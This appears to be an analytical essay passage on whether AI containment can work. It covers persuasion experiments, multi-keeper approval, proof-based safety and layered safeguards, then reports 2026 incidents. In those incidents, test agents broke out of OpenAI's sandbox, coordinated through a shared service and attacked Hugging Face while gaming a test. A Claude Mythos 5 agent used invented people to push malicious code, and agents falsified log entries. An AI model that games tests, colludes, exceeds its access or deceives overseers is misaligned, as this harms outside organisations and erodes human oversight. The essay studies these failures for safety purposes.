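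The games also differ from real containment in ways that made winning easier for the AI player in one respect and harder in another. The gatekeepers knew that there was no AI and that nothing would happen if they released it, so they had less reason to refuse. But the AI was played by a clever man with only two hours, and a superintelligence might do better. If the wins were genuine, they refute the claim that a firmly resolved person can always keep refusing. Yudkowsky claims no more than that, and describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

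### What controlled studies of persuasion measure

Researchers have since tested real chatbots on thousands of people, usually on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their view on an issue. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the initial change in their views.

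In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared hidden and open persuasion. They built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a barely detectable amount, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have changed about 1% of votes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation about 21%.

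A lack of opportunities limited the hidden campaign. Even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Earlier in the study, when the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and much of the shift remained three weeks later. A keeper who questions an AI all day gives it plenty of opportunities, so the paid conversations are probably the better guide. But colleagues can read logs of the keeper's conversations, and they would easily spot an open attempt at persuasion.

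Shifting an opinion is much easier than getting a guard to break a rule. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic partly because few Americans have settled views on it. A guard has explicit instructions, colleagues and a job to lose.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, come closer to the question by measuring what people do. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Participants had to give their names and email addresses, so signing took more commitment than answering a survey, but it was still a small favour to a cause such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. When the first experiment instead asked for tedious work, up to 100 clicks to raise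 money for the organisation behind the petition, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

In these experiments, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so studies of opinion may be a poor guide to what a keeper would do. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. If the same holds for keepers, one who already thinks a restraint is pointless is a greater risk than one the AI would have to persuade, and developers should choose keepers who believe in the restraints.

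These experiments report averages over thousands of members of the public, but a single lapse by one keeper may be enough for an escape. They also tested chatbots from 2025 and 2026, while the argument about keepers mainly concerns far more capable systems. The results make it implausible that a short chat with a current model would persuade a typical guard to release it, but they don't show whether a superintelligence could persuade the most susceptible member of a team.

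### Requiring several keepers to agree

An obvious precaution is to require more than one person to approve the AI's release. The role-plays provide no evidence about whether this would work, because their rules assumed a single gatekeeper who made the decision alone. Yudkowsky listed versions with a committee as ideas for others to try, and said he had no time to run them himself.

Whether extra keepers make containment safer depends on whether each can release the AI alone. Suppose there are five, and the AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one of them. If each can release it alone, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, which is worse than with a single keeper. If all five must agree, the chance falls to 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, assuming they decide independently. In practice it is probably higher, because the keepers read the same output, work for the same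 company and talk to each other, and the last to sign has seen the other four do so.

The same arithmetic applies to the AI's harmless outputs. If five people must approve every output, and each independently rejects one harmless output in ten by mistake, the team will block about 41% of them. A company that pays for the AI's output will be tempted to require fewer approvals.

Developers could go further and remove the keepers' ability to let the AI out. They could house it in a building with no network connection and require several departments to cooperate before anyone installs one. Persuading one tired person late at night would then not be enough. But Chalmers expected an AI's creators to keep some means of giving it more access, because many of the benefits come from that access.

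Rules about who may release the AI don't help with Alice's problem either. In the role-plays, a gatekeeper could accept a dangerous design from the AI without losing, because the AI was still in its box. In a real laboratory, five engineers might each approve that design without understanding it, and their agreement would show only that none of them had spotted anything wrong.

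## The case that containment can be made reliable enough

Some defenders of containment hope to prove mathematically that certain bad outcomes cannot happen, whatever the AI does. Others expect several ordinary safeguards, none of them perfect, to keep failures rare and small enough to tolerate. Still others want companies not to build a superintelligence that could act freely inside its box and talk to the staff on duty. Few defenders claim that a box would hold such a system.

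### Putting control before alignment

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he distinguishes containing an AI from aligning it, and he thinks containment has to come first. In a post quoted in the news item *Microsoft AI CEO*, he calls alignment without containment "the equivalent of asking nicely".

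One reason to put containment first is that developers may not notice an alignment mistake until the AI has a chance to act on it. If they have already limited what the AI can reach, they may survive the mistake and learn from it.

Suleyman uses "containment" more broadly than most computer scientists do. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, it means monitoring, curtailing and if necessary closing down a whole technology, so it includes licensing laws as well as locked rooms. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview about the book, he gave aircraft as an example of successful containment and credited a very strict licensing regime. He also expected people to keep control of AI because it runs on physical chips and cables. But of 213 other experts Axios had surveyed, only 19% were confident that humans would stay in control.

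The comparison with aircraft helps his case less than it might seem. Aviation became safe over many decades, as investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules. Each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. Licensing could make AI safe in the same way only if AI's early failures are also limited and leave evidence.

Suleyman has since become more specific about what companies should not build. Shehadi's *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* reports a BBC interview in which Suleyman named three capabilities that look uncontrollable to him: an AI's ability to improve itself, to set its own goals and to act with complete autonomy. He would instead build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that each work on a particular kind of problem and have real restrictions on their autonomy.

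Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s difficult challenge cases, while human doctors manage about 20% at most. A system like this needs patients' histories and test results but not the ability to move money, hire people or rewrite its own code, so its developers can withhold those powers without making it worse at medicine. He claims only that such systems pose "less severe" problems of containment and alignment.

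He is much less confident about an AI without these bounds. If it kept improving itself, people would have to keep containing and aligning it forever, with every company and government taking part. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee its safety. Permanent success is a very demanding condition, because even a small yearly chance of failure eventually adds up to near certainty.

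It is also unclear how narrow the proposed systems would be. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other models. Microsoft has narrowed its task, but the models it directs are general-purpose and can still do many other things. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that would help everyone learn and get things done, would not be confined to one domain. A developer who relies on narrowness for safety would have to limit the system's tools and permissions as well as its task.

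A more serious objection is that bounded systems may lose to unbounded ones. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss the "safety tax", what a developer gives up, usually in performance, to make a system safe. They point out that the AI of 2010 could not have caused a catastrophe, but that building only 2010-level AI is not a workable safety plan, because better AI is so valuable that many people would build it anyway. Suleyman asks for a much smaller sacrifice of the same kind. He accepts that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this. He now says it is time for the top companies to coordinate, including by disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

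So Suleyman gives a good reason to think a bounded system is easier to contain than an unbounded one, but much less reason to think everyone will stick to bounded systems. His position has also become stricter. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers should not build an AI they cannot align. This would make alignment a condition of building an AI, not just the next step after containment.

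### Proving what an AI cannot do

Suleyman wants developers to show that they can "provably" contain an AI, but he does not explain what would count as proof. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should build AI systems that are mathematically proven to meet requirements written by humans, and that no other path guarantees control. They expected advanced AI to write the proofs and to help turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify.

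*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote with many others, sets out a general form for such guarantees. It requires a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states the property that must hold. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an outright proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it need not describe everything.

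A small example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI runs the pump that fills a 100-litre water tank. Let x be the number of litres in the tank now, u the amount the pump adds in the next minute, and d the amount people draw off. The world model is that the level a minute later will be

x + u − d

where u is between 0 and 5 and d is never negative. The specification is that the level never goes above 100. Between the AI and the pump, the developers put a gate that keeps the pump off for the next minute whenever the tank holds more than 95 litres.

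The verifier has to show that the gate is enough. Suppose the tank starts with at most 100 litres. If it holds at most 95, the pump can add at most 5 in a minute, so the level will be at most 100 a minute later. If it holds more than 95, the gate keeps the pump off and the level cannot rise. In both cases the tank still holds at most 100 litres after a minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

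This proof doesn't depend on how the AI works. Even if the AI were a superintelligence that wanted to flood the building, the tank would not overflow as long as the world model was correct. Undecidability doesn't prevent the proof either, because the verifier checks a short, fixed rule rather than an arbitrary program. The proof gives a much better guarantee than any amount of testing could.

The proof applies to the equation, and the real tank may behave differently. If the sensor reads 3 litres too low, the gate will let the pump run when the tank really holds 98 litres, and the level can reach 103. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that world models err on the side of caution where feasible. Here the developers could lower the gate's threshold to 92, but they would have to anticipate the sensor error. If a plumber later connects a second pipe, no threshold will help, because the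 tank can fill while the pump is off.

The specification can also leave something out. The AI could keep the tank empty during a fire without breaking the rule. It could also switch the pump on and off to send Morse code, as an AI does with a cooling fan in Yampolskiy's example, because the rule limits only water. Dung and Mai likewise argue that, for mathematical guarantees in general, the formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude every catastrophe, or the provably safe system may perform so badly that nobody uses it.

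Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and the developers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. They can then conclude only that the chance of disaster is at most about 1%, because the proof doesn't cover the cases in which the model is wrong. The true figure may be far lower, since not every omission leads to disaster. But a better proof won't reduce the 1%. For that, the developers would need a better model of the world, or more reason to trust the one they have.

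For most jobs people want AI to do, nobody can write the world model in one line. An agent that handles a company's email affects customers, suppliers and staff, and no equation describes how they will react. Developers would probably have to train a world model on data, and a model that usually predicts well can still be dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can grow into unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes agents that would learn a world model while building a simplified version of it for formal checking, and it cites research that shows how to measure the error the simplification introduces. Knowing the size of that error is much better than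 not knowing it, but a measurement made in familiar conditions may not hold in conditions the AI itself creates.

Part of Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast has held up well. By late 2026, AI systems could write very long proofs of hard mathematical theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line. Such proofs suit containment because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

The obvious use is to verify the containment software. Around 2009, researchers spent roughly 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If AI systems can now do most of that work, a developer could reasonably hope for proofs covering the sandbox, the network gate and the program that records what the AI does. That would remove many of the software bugs that let programs escape sandboxes, but not hardware flaws, because such proofs usually assume that the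 hardware works properly.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the AI itself. A mathematical theorem has an exact statement and needs no world model. Nobody has an equally exact statement of "this AI will not harm people", so even a machine that can prove almost anything cannot yet prove this. An AI could suggest a definition, but people would then have to judge whether it captured what they meant, which is the same problem Alice has with the invention she doesn't understand. The programme used to have difficulty both stating the right property and proving it, but by late 2026 the difficulty is mostly in stating it.

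### Treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

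*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that "superintelligence", as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea. It distinguishes a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. Humans became powerful through tools, not through raw intelligence alone. On this view, an AI's power depends heavily on what people connect it to, which they can decide case by case.

Engineers already have many ways to limit what a machine can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes auditing, monitoring, formal verification and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An AI that schedules meetings, for example, could read calendars but not payroll. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when some measurement passes a limit, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. Fail-safes put a system into a harmless state when something breaks.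 Most of these methods would work the same way whether or not the AI was aligned.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still emphasise institutions but expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They favour a wide range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

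Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, matters when containment has failed or when somebody else's AI never had any. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their main example. When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to the internet. Tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders a great deal, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do.

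Kapoor and Narayanan would protect people against biological attacks in a similar way. Even with an AI's help, an attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills. Companies that make DNA for customers could screen orders, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures would work against an attacker who used a contained AI, an escaped one or none at all. By contrast, a policy of keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands depends on a single barrier, and Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are only months behind the best ones.

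They don't expect this to be painless. When internet attacks were new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also explain that governments have done too little because resilience needs money, laws and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the executive. Private money has started to arrive. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. A power grid that comes to depend on AI for its daily running may become less able to recover from an AI failure.

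### How much protection layers add

Engineers usually compensate for imperfect safeguards by using several at once. They often call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but an accident gets through only where the holes line up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes versions of this approach in nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it for general-purpose AI, with some layers outside the model, such as controls on training data.

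If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without working out how much a layer helps. Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together only once in ten billion times, which makes them far more reliable than the single safeguard. If they always fail together, the chance of failure is still 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing.

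Real safeguards usually fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance of a shared cause that defeats every layer at once, and let q be the chance that any one layer fails when that cause is absent. With n layers, the chance that all of them fail is

c + (1 − c)q^n

The table compares fully independent layers with layers that have a 1% chance of failing together from a shared cause. Each layer's overall chance of failure is 10% in both columns, so q is about 9.1% in the second.

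| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1% |

A second layer helps a lot in both cases. After the third, more layers do almost nothing about the shared cause, and even ten are no better than the single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. A developer in this position should look for whatever could defeat all the layers instead of adding more. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had this problem in March 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

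AI safeguards could share many causes of failure. A company may use copies of one model to write, defend and test its software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a flaw the model doesn't recognise can then pass through all three stages. Using models from different companies may help less than it seems to. The paper cites research on many pairs of models, which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. The research also found that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

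Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment methods. The cheap methods that fit easily into current training, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, had almost all their weaknesses in common. The methods with fewer weaknesses were expensive. Their analysis was theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. It covered alignment, not containment, but one of their conclusions applies to both. A less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons from the safeguards already in place. For example, a physical switch on the network cable might add more than a fourth software filter.

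The formula also leaves out deliberate attempts to escape. Unlike a tsunami, a capable AI trying to escape would look for the weakness that all the layers share. Failure rates from ordinary use, or from tests on weaker models, could then be far too low. This is the best reason to doubt that methods from aviation and chemical plants will work for AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right but calls the idea that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". It objects that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but it doesn't search for ways around its safeguards, as a capable AI might.

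Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that they don't expect such an AI. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly races ahead, and describe what they see as the median outcome without trying to predict what lies beyond it. Planning around the median outcome is sensible for most purposes, but it is less suited to deciding whether containment is reliable, because the worst failures may come from less likely outcomes. If there were a 5% chance that an AI would actively search for gaps in its safeguards, a safety plan would have to cover that case.

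### Tolerable risk from limited systems

None of these proposals depends on containing every possible AI, so the proof that no program can check every AI for harm doesn't refute them. Suleyman would limit what companies build, the guaranteed safe programme would limit an AI to actions whose effects somebody can model, and Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power that people hand over. Much of the safety in each proposal comes from these limits. A medical system without a bank account, a pump behind a gate and a scheduling agent that can't open the payroll are all easier to contain than an AI without such limits, however intelligent the underlying model is.

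Some risk remains even then, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. In aviation and medicine, developers have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a level a regulator has set. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests the same approach for AI, and notes that a safety case may cover only some of the dangers, so outside experts should look for the ones it misses. Yampolskiy would reject any level above zero when human survival is at stake. That standard seems far too strict for a diagnostic system with few permissions, since a failure would probably harm some patients rather than humanity as a whole. But for an AI that improves itself and acts freely across the internet, nobody has yet made a safety case that would meet even a much looser standard.

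## What the containment failures of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations while taking hacking tests. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, and they usually switch off its safety filters first so that the score reflects its full ability. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier the company had built. The other agents already had internet access. The British institute had allowed it on purpose, and Anthropic's agents had it because of a configuration mistake.

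### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. All the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

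On July 7 the company began launching tens of thousands of agents. METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages inside the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

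The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution of the intended kind, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flag they had calculated. This is a problem for Bostrom's incentive methods, which rely on an AI gaining less by defecting than by cooperating. The agents gained nothing from the attack, but carried it out because they misunderstood the rules.

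Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a few that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. Persuasion therefore played a part in this escape, but only between AI agents, with no human keeper involved.

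The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, and some of them put private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026), and by July 19 agents had gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The damage was small for an attack by 700 agents, probably because they were looking for information about a test. Luck may also have helped, since many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why.

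OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Agents in training began leaving each other messages in May, and one of the company's teams saw some of this activity late that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package service as a message board. OpenAI admits in its technical report that the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they knew about. Tests restarted on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

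Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

OpenAI then stopped the test, locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the models it planned to release next. It now requires monitoring software to read agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models train or take tests with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and California sued the company over it in November.

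METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, and the agreement excluded the question of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators did not catch these agents lying but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to keep the developers' observations accurate as well as to prevent escape. OpenAI's container also failed to keep them accurate, though only slightly as far as anyone can tell.

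### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It left internet access on, partly so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

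In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, about three days after the behaviour had begun, and has found no resulting harm.

The agents misused access they had been given, and none tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well sandboxes contain AI, but better evidence about what an AI may do when its only limit is its own view of what the task allows. It is also a rare real case of an AI trying to persuade a human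 gatekeeper. One refusal proves little, and AISI says that in several cases the attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance made the difference.

AISI later recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make attacks less frequent. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar though less pronounced results in other companies' models. Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones, whereas Chalmers had worried that an AI in a simulated world would correctly work out that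 its world was simulated. Testers apparently can't correct this mistake just by telling the model what is real.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the conduct severe, with both overreach and dishonesty. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because better training had improved the newer models or because the models had noticed that they were in a test.

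AISI began changing its containment without waiting for an answer. It is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and it now requires a specific justification for internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such access as standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident.

### Incidents in Anthropic's own tests

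On July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

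The same outside partner built all four tests. The agents' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Claude's conduct is easier to excuse than Mythos 5's in the British test because Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings. Anthropic has less excuse for the containment failure, since it was relying on a limit that did not exist and, in the January case, took about seven months to find out. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has told the affected organisations, and both it and OpenAI paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

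### What insiders say about unreleased models

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the problem has since grown beyond what better settings can fix. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees fear that executives will put profits first.

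OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The report is hard to weigh because it describes none of these tests. "Contain" could mean that models broke out of sandboxes, or only that they cheated and ignored instructions. Alarmed employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources, and some of what they said fits statements on the record. Anthropic's head of alignment, for example, wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

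The existence of stronger unreleased models is weaker evidence, because a company can hold a model back for reasons unrelated to danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using such a model heavily for its own work and had no plans to release it, but the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release.

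Anthropic's point about internal use seems right, and the Hugging Face attack supports it. Most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Keeping a model in-house stops customers from misusing it, but the model still runs on the company's own computers, often with fewer safeguards than released models have.

### Containment as practised and the best available

Containment failed in these incidents as the companies practised it. Nobody was using the best available containment, so the incidents don't show that it would have failed too.

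OpenAI's sandbox fell far short of strict boxing. Babcock and colleagues had recommended years earlier that simultaneous experiments be unable to communicate, but OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that shared one package service, which was connected to the internet. The company says it was balancing security against usefulness, since some tasks needed extra software.

OpenAI had also left its best safeguards off. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test it designed afterwards, giving a model the same standing instructions and surrounding software as ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in some cases. These figures come from OpenAI alone. It had also improved its monitoring while investigating this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic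 about attacks that look different. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on June 27.

Other details support the pessimists. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The repairs in early July delayed them by about a day. Because the agents shared their discoveries, hundreds could soon use a flaw that one of them had found.

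The repairs also didn't address what the research model had learned in training, a problem that Babcock and colleagues' advice doesn't cover. They wanted developers to restore the hardware to a clean state between experiments, and OpenAI did wipe the message board when it rebuilt the service. But the model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that this training had rewarded some of the more elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things later. Cleaning the computers doesn't remove a habit from a model's weights, so a developer who wants a clean start after a containment failure in training may also have to go back to an earlier version of the model and lose the work done since.

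The British and Anthropic cases are mainly evidence about the people who set up the barriers, since the agents had no network barrier to overcome. AISI writes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic wrongly believed its agents were offline. Better software could prevent some mistakes of this kind, for example by blocking a test from starting until a separate program has confirmed that the agent can't reach the internet.

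### Why no failure rate follows

The failure rate calculated from these reports depends almost entirely on what one counts. Ten of AISI's 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, which is about 8%. Anthropic found three incidents in its first search of 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and four in its wider search of 481 million, or one in about 120 million. The highest rate is roughly ten million times the lowest. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI gave its agents a hard task and an open connection.

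The published cases are also a skewed sample. A company has to explain what happened when its agents break into someone else's servers, but it has no reason to announce that a sandbox worked. Some failures go unnoticed, as Anthropic's January incident did for months, and others get little attention. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and has asked companies to log them systematically. To estimate how often containment fails, companies would also need to record how often similar agents with similar opportunities stayed inside.

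Even a perfect record of successes can mean less than it seems to. Suppose a container holds in every one of n independent trials, and p is the chance of an escape in each. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this gives p of about 3/n. So 300 successes in a row suggest an escape rate below 1%, and 30,000 suggest a rate below 0.01%.

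But copies of one model behind the same barrier are not independent trials, so 30,000 agents that share what they learn may amount to little more than one trial. With n = 1, the formula gives p = 0.95, so a single success is compatible with almost any failure rate. A company would learn more from running fewer agents across many models, containers and kinds of task than from running a huge number of copies of one model for a week without incident.

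### What would separate the two readings

People who think containment is infeasible can say that the agents beat a sandbox a leading company had tested, and that later models will be better at it. Those who blame engineering faults can point to the shared service, the missing monitors and the alert that staff set aside. The events of July fit both explanations, so deciding between them will require new evidence on which their predictions differ.

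In the most direct test of the engineering explanation, outside testers would put the model that escaped into the rebuilt environment, with every monitor running and a similar mix of possible and impossible tasks. OpenAI has kept the model's weights, but they are encrypted and researchers can't access them. If the original faults were ordinary engineering faults, the model should stay inside, or staff should stop it before it reaches anyone else. If it escaped again through another unknown flaw, the engineering explanation would look much weaker. Because a failure could repeat the original harm, OpenAI would need to run the test on computers with no physical connection to anything important.

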